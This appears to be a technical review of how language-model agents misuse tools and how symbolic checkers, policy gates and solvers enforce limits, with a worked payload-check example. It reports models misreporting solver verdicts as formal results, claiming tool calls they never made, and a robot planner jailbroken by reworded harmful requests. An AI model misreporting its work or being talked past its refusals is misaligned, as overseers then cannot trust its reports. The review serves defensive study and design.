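*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small models call a calculator when they need one. Each model first attempted each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator. If a model got a problem wrong even once, the researchers counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. They then made the calculator available.

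| Model | Needed calls skipped | Unneeded calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 140 of 578 (24%) | 1,526 of 3,422 (45%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 581 of 834 (70%) | 481 of 3,166 (15%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,204 of 1,623 (74%) | 335 of 2,377 (14%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,559 of 2,085 (75%) | 600 of 1,915 (31%) |

Three of the four models skipped at least 70% of the tool calls they needed, so a small guard model that is given a calculator may not use it. A skipped call does not always mean a wrong answer, because a model that was right nine times out of ten still counted as needing help.

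Larger models also skip useful calls. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 skipped many calculator calls that would have corrected its answers to the word problems. When Mistral Small 3.1 squared numbers of up to 40 digits, a calculator would have corrected 656 of its 1,000 answers, but the model skipped the call on 305 of those 656. Several other models called the calculator on nearly every multiplication, whether they needed it or not. Overusing the calculator is a better fault in a guard than skipping useful calls, because an unneeded calculation takes very little compute.

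The prompt's wording can determine whether a model uses a calculator at all. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the researchers told Qwen3 to use the calculator only when direct calculation risked an error. A Gemma 3 model given the same instructions never called it, so they had to write different ones for Gemma. Operators who discourage calls to save money take a similar risk. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Most of the models then dropped necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. One small Qwen model lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task that it saved.

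Step-by-step reasoning can also interfere with tool use. When Sun and colleagues asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The tasks included factual questions and code tracing as well as arithmetic. An operator who adds both remedies to a Llama guard should count the actual tool calls in the logs, because the model may write about calls it never made.

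Both studies found that a linear probe could often predict from a model's hidden state whether the model needed the tool. In most of the mismatches that Cheng and colleagues traced, the hidden state correctly indicated whether the tool was needed, but the model did not act accordingly. A probe could therefore trigger the call, but if the calculation is the same every time, a check that the model cannot skip is simpler.

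### Values in the wrong unit

Even a strong model can lose track of units when it works with several programs at once. del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, gave models a problem from GTOC 12, a 2023 competition in which teams planned routes for spacecraft that mine asteroids. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs for the task and tried to repair them, with up to 20 attempts on each of its 20 best drafts. The researchers read more than 600 attempts by hand. (That is more than 20 times 20, so the count probably includes an earlier round with 50 drafts.)

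The paper describes inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most critical and pervasive source of error, but does not count the cases. The agent mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds. It often combined units from the problem statement with a software library's default units without converting them. Its instructions included a warning about exactly this. None of the attempts produced a valid solution, although the same model's written plans scored fairly well with an LLM judge.

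The gripper could fail in the same way if its rule is in pounds and a library function returns mass in kilograms by default, even though a payload check is far simpler than a spacecraft program and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model. Naming the field `mass_kg` instead of `mass` would show the model the unit where it uses the value.

### Invented values

The model also has to fill in the other details of a call. For *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, read descriptions of seven sets of tools and invent 337 test scenarios, including the calls an agent should make. A second Gemini model graded the resulting 391 records, and only 42% had perfect arguments, the values a model passes to a tool. No tool ran, and there was no real data to check the values against, so the 42% is not a success rate for working agents.

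Subject to those limits, the results show that the model almost never invented a tool (3 of 893 calls), but wrong values were by far the most common fault in its arguments, with 223 records. Some records must appear under more than one fault, because the fault counts add up to 360 and only about 227 records had imperfect arguments. A judge from a different company also found wrong values to be the main problem. Results were worst for tools with many optional settings, which is a reason to give a guard a calculator that takes only two numbers and two units.

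Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, ran the tool calls on simulated data from five kinds of factory and a warehouse. Qwen3-32B was asked 72 questions, such as which failures were most common at the bonding station. In 31 cases (43%) it made up an identifier, for example searching for BOND-1 when the station was listed in the database as S4. According to the text, 27 of these searches returned nothing, and the model treated the empty result as a sign that there was no data or no problem. In one case it praised the quality of the station that had the most defects on its line that week. The paper's table, however, lists the 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, so the total number of questions that went wrong is unclear.

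When the tool accepted only identifiers from a fixed list, the model invented none. A gripper's operator could use the same method to stop a guard from looking up a box that doesn't exist. This method would not stop the guard from entering 8 kg for a 9.5 kg box, because almost any number is a valid weight. To prevent that, the software has to copy the weight from the record.

Other tests differ on how common such errors are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested regularly passed incorrect values. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), invented values were less common than choosing the wrong tool or making redundant calls. A guard whose only tool is a calculator can't choose the wrong tool, so errors in values matter more for it than their share of the errors in that benchmark suggests.

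### Results that the model misreads

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model Wu and colleagues tested, called the calculator on 97% of the word problems and got 2% of them right. When it had to use the calculator every time, it corrected 10 answers but got 219 wrong that it had gotten right without the calculator. On the multiplications, it corrected none and got 166 wrong that it had previously gotten right. Other models got nearly everything right with the same calculator, so the problem was how this model used it. The results don't show whether it entered the wrong expressions or ignored the correct output.

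A stronger model can explain a result wrongly. In one case that del Campo and colleagues describe, the agent passed a distance in astronomical units to a program that takes kilometres. One astronomical unit is about 150 million km, so the program found no route. The agent concluded that its range of launch dates was too narrow, widened it and tried again, without printing the distance to check it. In Chethan's factories, the model also misread empty results, but there it mistook the failure for good news.

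For a guard, the second kind of misreading is worse. If a search for the box's weight returns nothing and the model treats that as zero, every box without a recorded weight passes. A tool can make this less likely by returning an error that names the missing field instead of an empty result. It can also return the verdict in words, such as "block: 20.94 lb exceeds the limit of 20 lb", which is harder to misread than "true".

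## Whether symbolic checkers fix the errors

A model with a calculator can skip it, or enter 8 kg for a box that weighs 9.5 kg. A mandatory symbolic checker prevents both errors. The operator puts it between the agent and the gripper, so every lift command has to pass through it. The checker takes the box's weight from the warehouse record, not from the agent, and uses ordinary code to determine whether the lift goes ahead.

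According to Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the checker's guarantee holds however badly the agent reasons, as long as the surrounding software intercepts every action before it takes effect and gives the checker accurate facts. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the policy, which the paper assumes is correct.

Samani and Atkeson review a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first 100 plans included 40 valid ones. When GPT-4 also judged the plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. When it instead received feedback from a symbolic validator, which approves only plans that follow the task's rules, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would probably judge such plans much better, but the validator's results don't depend on which model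 wrote the plan.

### A unit-aware check for the gripper

A check for the 20 lb gripper takes about a dozen lines of Python:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

KG_PER = {"kg": Decimal("1"),
          "g":  Decimal("0.001"),
          "lb": Decimal("0.45359237")}
LIMIT = Decimal("20") * KG_PER["lb"]    # 9.0718474 kg
SCALE_ERROR = Decimal("0.01")           # kg

def may_lift(value, unit):
    try:
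        mass = Decimal(value) * KG_PER[unit]
        return 0 < mass and mass + SCALE_ERROR <= LIMIT
    except Exception:
        return False                    # block
```

`KG_PER` gives the size of each accepted unit in kilograms, and the check uses it to convert both the limit and the box's weight to kilograms before comparing them. The function blocks the lift if the lookup fails because the unit is missing or isn't on the list, or if the weight is missing or in a form that Python can't read. A weight written as 1.494 × 10⁴ would therefore cause a false alarm, like the answers that Atta-Duncan's parser rejected, but not a miss. The test that the mass is above zero blocks boxes whose missing weight the database has stored as 0.

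`SCALE_ERROR` is the tolerance. It allows for a warehouse scale that reads up to 10 g too low.

| Record | Mass plus tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 kg | 9.51 kg | block |
| 8 kg | 8.01 kg | allow |
| 18 lb | 8.17 kg | allow |
| 9.5, no unit | – | block |
| 20 lb | 9.08 kg | block |

The last row is a deliberate false alarm. A box that reads exactly 20 lb on the scale may weigh 20.02 lb, so this check blocks it. An operator who trusts the scale can set the tolerance to zero, and the box then passes.

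The agent's command then needs to contain only the box's number, though the agent can still name the wrong box.

Whether a rule catches a missing number also depends on how its comparison is written. Software often represents a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false. A rule that blocks a box if its mass is above the limit would therefore let through a box whose mass is NaN, while a rule that allows a box only if its mass is within the limit would block it. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction in NOMOS, their system for turning written policies into code. If the necessary fact is missing, a rule that blocks while a condition holds does nothing, but a rule that blocks until a condition holds will block by default.

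### Floating-point numbers at an exact limit

The code uses Python's `Decimal` type because ordinary floating-point numbers can give the wrong verdict when a quantity is exactly at its limit. A floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two, with about 16 significant digits. The number 0.1 has no exact form of this kind, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, so the computer stores a close approximation. The errors can show up in a sum:

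0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004.

Suppose an agent may spend at most $0.30 on a service, has already spent $0.10 and now proposes to spend $0.20. The total is exactly at the cap, but a check that uses floating-point numbers blocks the payment. Such a check can also allow a total it should block. Adding ten 0.1s one at a time gives 0.9999999999999999, so a rule that requires a total below 1 would pass a total of exactly 1.

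For a box that weighs about 9 kg, the rounding error is around a trillionth of a gram. It can't hurt anyone, and it changes the verdict only if the quantity is at the limit or extremely close to it. But agents sometimes aim for exactly the limit, as Qwen3-Max did with its 15% cap.

The usual remedy for money is to count in whole cents, which a computer adds exactly. A percentage cap needs a little more care because division may not give an exact decimal result either. For a 15% cap, the check can compare 100 times the holding with 15 times the account's value instead of dividing. Another option is to keep floating-point numbers and allow an excess of up to a billionth of a dollar. This is safe for amounts in whole cents because the smallest real excess is one cent.

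### How NOMOS turns a policy into a gate

A programmer can easily write one rule for a gripper, but a company's policy may contain dozens of rules in ordinary prose. That is why people want a language model to translate them. NOMOS translates the rules in four passes and then enforces the result with a policy gate.

1. Parse. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
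2. Extract. A language model matches each clause with a condition from a fixed list and with the tools that the rule should cover. This is the only pass that uses a model, and it runs five times.
3. Resolve. Code looks for defects that would stop a rule from working, and repairs or rejects the rule. It then keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced.
4. Materialize. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

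While the agent works, the gate tests each tool call against these rules. It accepts facts only from the results of earlier tool calls and from the customer's own messages, so an agent can't get an action approved by claiming that the customer agreed to it. When the gate blocks a call, it returns an error that names the rule, and the agent can try something else. Each decision took three microseconds on average. For comparison, Yu and colleagues built a guard in which a language model read the conversation before every change. With that guard, the simulated conversations took 74% longer than with the gate.

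The extract pass produced 79 candidate rules for an airline and 53 for a shop. The resolve pass found these structural defects:

| Defect | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's consent for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on a detail that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
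| The rule covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The four rules in the first row came from a clause requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity first. They blocked every tool, including the two that verify identity, until the agent had verified the customer, so the agent could never have used any tool.

Most of the remaining candidates were duplicates, which left 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. In a separate trial without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

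None of the defects in the table is a wrong number, and the design largely keeps the model from handling numbers. The airline's rules include at most five passengers per booking, at most three gift cards per payment, and free cancellation within 24 hours. But the model only picks a condition such as "too many passengers" from the list, and the number five is in code people prepared beforehand. If a programmer had typed 6 instead, the resolve pass would not have detected the error, because it never compares a condition's meaning with the clause.

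Replaying old conversations can catch some of these errors in meaning. In a trial with a telecom company's policy, one clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should request it. The rule passed every structural check. When Yu and colleagues tested it on recorded conversations that had ended successfully, it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

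The replay would also detect a reversed inequality sign in the gripper check, because the check would block nearly every ordinary box. But it would miss a limit of 20 kg instead of 20 lb, because that error blocks too few boxes and the replay only detects rules that block too many.

### What the gate prevented and what it cost

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent was Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion weights. They counted violations with the hand-written checker they had compared with an LLM judge. The table shows how many of the agent's changes to the business's records broke one of the business's rules.

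| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The same ten airline rules also worked for a different agent, Llama-3.3-70B, whose violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. The second figure is very rough because that agent made only 28 changes with the gate in place, two of them violations.

These results are good evidence for mandatory gates in general but provide little evidence about numerical limits, because the gate mostly enforced a rule that the agent must get the customer's consent before each change. This rule accounted for 61% of the 226 blocked calls at the airline and 84% of the 208 at the shop. It is also a strict reading of the policy. If one "yes" may cover several changes the agent announced together, the airline's rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the shop's from 13.6%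 to 5.3%.

The three remaining airline violations were the wrong baggage charges, which the gate let through because NOMOS had not produced a rule about them. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline's policy and eight of the twelve in the shop's. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 broke clauses for which NOMOS had no rule.

The gate reduced the agent's success only slightly, if at all. At the airline, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance. The share it completed correctly in each of three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is unlikely to be chance. An action that breaks the airline's policy usually spoils the task too, so blocking it lets the agent try again. At the shop, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could easily be chance.

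Some of the blocked work was legitimate. Under the airline's policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but these passengers can change cabin. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, and NOMOS applied the rule to the whole tool, so it blocked both. Of 43 sampled airline refusals, 15 blocked only a change of cabin. Yu and colleagues identify four of these as false alarms. An LLM judge rejected the other 11 cabin changes for reasons the gate doesn't check, such as how the agent had presented the price.

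In another case, a customer had approved a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate treated the customer's approval as used up and blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a person instead of asking for approval again.

Other kinds of rules can reduce task success much more. Yu and colleagues also wrote policies for four office and banking assistants that mostly restricted them to recipients, links and files the user had named. On ordinary tasks, success fell from 75% to 70% for a travel assistant and from 90.5% to 14.3% for an assistant in a workplace chat system, which often has to act on names and links from other people's messages. A payload limit wouldn't have this problem, because it depends only on the weight of the box.

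### Datalog, Cedar and solvers

NOMOS can only use conditions that someone has already programmed. Other systems let a person or a model write rules more freely in a formal language.

Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. One simple rule they give as an example denies a protected action if no approval is on record. Their monitor also keeps a graph of which messages and tool results influenced each action, so it has the history needed to compute a running total. The monitor treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a rule that denies overweight boxes never applies to a box without a recorded weight, and the system then applies its default. For a safety limit, the default should be to deny.

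Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, has the narrower purpose of deciding whether a user or agent may perform a given action. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro translate an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles patient records into Cedar. Cedar's own software checked the result for syntax errors, unknown fields, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. A second model judged whether the rules matched the policy's meaning.

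Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded conversations in which the agent worked on ordinary tasks. In three versions of the test, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the conversations in which the agent tried to write to a record. They take this as a sign that their rules cover much more of the policy than the 23 rules another team had earlier coded by hand. It could equally mean that the rules raise many false alarms. Two of the rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, and rules that stop nearly every write would make the agent useless for updating records. The study didn't measure how many of the blocked writes were legitimate.

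Cedar also keeps no memory between decisions, so other software would have to supply any running total, such as the office-supplies agent's daily spending.

A solver can test a rule as well as apply it. An SMT solver such as Z3 determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once and, if so, can give an example. If the limit for a box is 20 lb but a model has written a rule that allows up to 20 kg, the solver could search for a mass that the rule allows but that is above 20 lb. It would return a mass such as 9.5 kg, which proves that the rule is wrong. If no such mass existed, the solver would report that, which would prove that the rule never allows a box over the limit.

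### Errors in translation

A solver can't correct a formula that doesn't match the original text. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, measured how often small models translate logic problems into formulas equivalent to a reference answer. On the first attempt, the models got between 4% (Mistral-7B) and 43% (Qwen3-14B) right. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16% to 44% after training on translations by a stronger model. The untrained models' percentages are consistent with a test of only 96 problems, and the study gives no score for a leading model.

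*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process on real confidentiality agreements. A model translated a contract clause and a claim about it into logic, and the solver Z3 determined whether the claim followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. The final verdict was wrong in 25.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, with three other models in between. Some models wrote code that didn't run even after three rounds of repair. Others added assumptions that were not in the contract, and Z3 then reasoned correctly from them. Part of the error rate may come from the labels, because two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the cases.

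Contract clauses are much vaguer than a payload limit, so the risk for a rule like the gripper's is probably lower than these rates. Translating agent rules may work better. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier system, AgentSpec, in which a model wrote safety rules for robots and other embodied agents. The rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so nearly everything they flagged was a real hazard, but they missed about 29% of the hazards.

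None of these studies counts how often a model writes the wrong number, unit or inequality sign, and nobody else seems to have published such a count. There are only individual cases, such as the airline checklist that allowed three free bags instead of four. People make these mistakes too, as the wrong fentanyl factor in MedCalc-Bench shows, so a count would be most useful if it compared models with programmers on the same rules.

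### Rules for robots and drones

A robot's safety rules often depend on what is around it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which divides the work of applying these rules between a model and ordinary software.

1. The designer writes general rules in plain language. The experiments used three: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.
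2. A language model reads these rules together with the robot's current map, which lists places and objects. It never sees the user's request, so the user can't talk it out of a rule.
3. The model writes specific constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. One might be that the robot never goes to region 2.
4. Software turns the constraints into a finite-state machine and runs the robot's plan through it step by step. If the plan violates a constraint, the robot follows the constraints instead.

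The test used 70 requests for harmful actions, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person, in three simulated environments. The robot's planner, built on GPT-4o, refused almost all of them when asked directly. When the requests were worded to get around its refusals, the robot carried out 92.3% without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. In a test of 35 requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the rate from 100% to zero. All the safe tasks still succeeded, though there were only ten.

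The software enforced every constraint it received, so the remaining failures came from constraints that the model had missed or got wrong. The model had to recognize, for instance, that a hammer could serve as a weapon. In one set of tests, having the model write out its reasoning before the constraints cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 12.8% to 4.3%.

The three rules restrict whole actions, such as going to a region or lifting a box, and none sets a numerical limit. To apply a 20 lb payload limit, the model would have to read box 17's weight of 9.5 kg on the map, compare it with 20 lb and decide whether to write that the robot must never lift the box. The software would then enforce the model's decision, whether or not the model had converted the units correctly. A designer could avoid this by having ordinary code make the comparison and pass only the result to the model.

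PEACE, a drone system by Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), uses ordinary code to compare movements with numeric limits. A language model writes the whole flight plan in advance as a list of commands, and a separate program inspects each movement before it reaches the autopilot. If the target altitude is outside the permitted band, the program changes it to the nearest permitted value. If the target is outside a boundary around the take-off point, the program cancels the command and returns an error, and the model can revise the plan.

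The boundary is a simple combined limit. If it is a circle with a radius of 50 m, a target that lies x metres east and y metres north of the take-off point has to satisfy

x² + y² ≤ 50².

A target 40 m east and 40 m north is about 57 m away, so it is out of bounds even though neither coordinate is above 50. The program can't miss this, but a model might, as GPT-5.4 missed the sum in its trading account.

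The evidence for PEACE is preliminary. Uysal and colleagues tried 108 requests in simulation, eight of them meant to violate a limit, but did not report a violation rate. They found that the model planned most reliably when the request gave explicit distances and altitudes, because each number went straight into a command.

The altitude limit also catches a unit error only if the resulting altitude is outside the permitted range. Suppose the range is 2 to 30 m and a user asks for 20 feet (6.1 m). If the model passes on 20 and the autopilot reads it as metres, the check allows the command and the drone climbs to more than three times the intended height. A request for 100 feet would become 100 m, which the check would reduce to 30 m. That is close to the 30.5 m the user wanted, so the conversion error might go unnoticed for a long time.

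### Faults that a checker can't see

A symbolic checker enforces the rule it is given, even if that rule is wrong. The ban on cabin changes and the telecom rule lead to false alarms, while a payload limit of 20 kg instead of 20 lb would lead to missed violations.

Wrong inputs get through in the same way. If a worker types 5.9 kg for a 9.5 kg box, the unit-aware check finds a valid number and a valid unit, and allows the lift. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly wrong map would make RoboGuard fail. More generally, Samani and Atkeson point out that a filter can block only the violations its own model of the world can predict.

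Some limits depend on facts that no record contains. The airline allows certain cancellations if the customer's insurance covers the reason, but the customer gives that reason only in conversation. The policy also requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking for consent. Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their hand-written rules because a program can't reliably tell whether the agent has met it. The same problem arises when the gripper has to lift a closed carton that nobody has weighed. A checker designed to fail closed blocks such cases and sends them to a person, which is safe but may be expensive if there are many.

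Finally, a model can misreport a solver's correct result. Wang and colleagues asked each model to predict Z3's verdict on formulas the model had written, and then ran Z3 themselves. The models often reported that a claim followed from the contract, or contradicted it, when Z3 had found neither. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" because an informal guess looks like the output of a formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate fell to 28.6% when they excluded invalid formulas.

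For all five models, the verdicts the model reported were still more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% with its reported verdicts and 74.5% with Z3. This is probably because the models could still read the contract's meaning where their formulas failed to capture it. The higher accuracy makes the invented solver results harder to notice, because someone who looks only at accuracy would prefer them. A guardrail can avoid this problem by taking the verdict directly from the solver.

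### Testing the rules before deployment

The best argument for symbolic checkers is that people can look for most of these faults before the gripper lifts anything. The rule is a few lines of code that a reviewer can read. It also gives the same verdict every time, so each test has to run only once. A handful of tests would expose the most likely errors in a gripper rule that a model had written, here with the tolerance set to zero:

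| Error in the rule | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| 20 kg instead of 20 lb | A 9.5 kg box must not pass |
| "Under 20" instead of "at most 20" | A box of exactly 20 lb must pass |
| Inequality sign reversed | An 8 kg box must pass |
| Missing unit read as kilograms | A weight of 8 with no unit must not pass |

Showing that a language model rarely misses a violation can take thousands of tests. For a symbolic checker that applies a rule with a single threshold, one test just below the limit and one just above it are enough to locate the threshold, and reading the code confirms that nothing else affects the verdict.

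Solvers can help with longer rules. Hou and colleagues had a model translate each statement ten times and used Z3 to group the translations that were logically equivalent. An operator could do the same with a safety rule. If some translations allow a box of exactly 20 lb and others don't, the solver can return that case, and a person can decide which reading is right. The method won't detect a mistake that all ten translations share.

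Yu and colleagues counted violations with hand-written rules that contained the same error about cabin changes as the rules from NOMOS, so they counted ten permitted changes at the airline as violations. They found the error only when they examined individual refusals. Without those ten cases, the airline's original rate would have been 63.5% instead of 66.3%.

Rules that pass their tests individually can also fail together. NOMOS checks each rule separately for deadlocks, and Yu and colleagues built two rules that both passed even though each blocked the tool the other needed. This can't happen with a gripper that has only one limit, but a robot with rules about payload, reach and distance from people needs to have them tested together.

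Tests before deployment also can't cover later changes in the data. Suppose a warehouse weighs its boxes in pounds and then buys scales that report kilograms without naming the unit. The unit-aware check would block every box, and someone would notice within minutes. A check that assumed pounds would keep working normally for most boxes, but it would read a 15 kg box as 15 lb and allow the lift.
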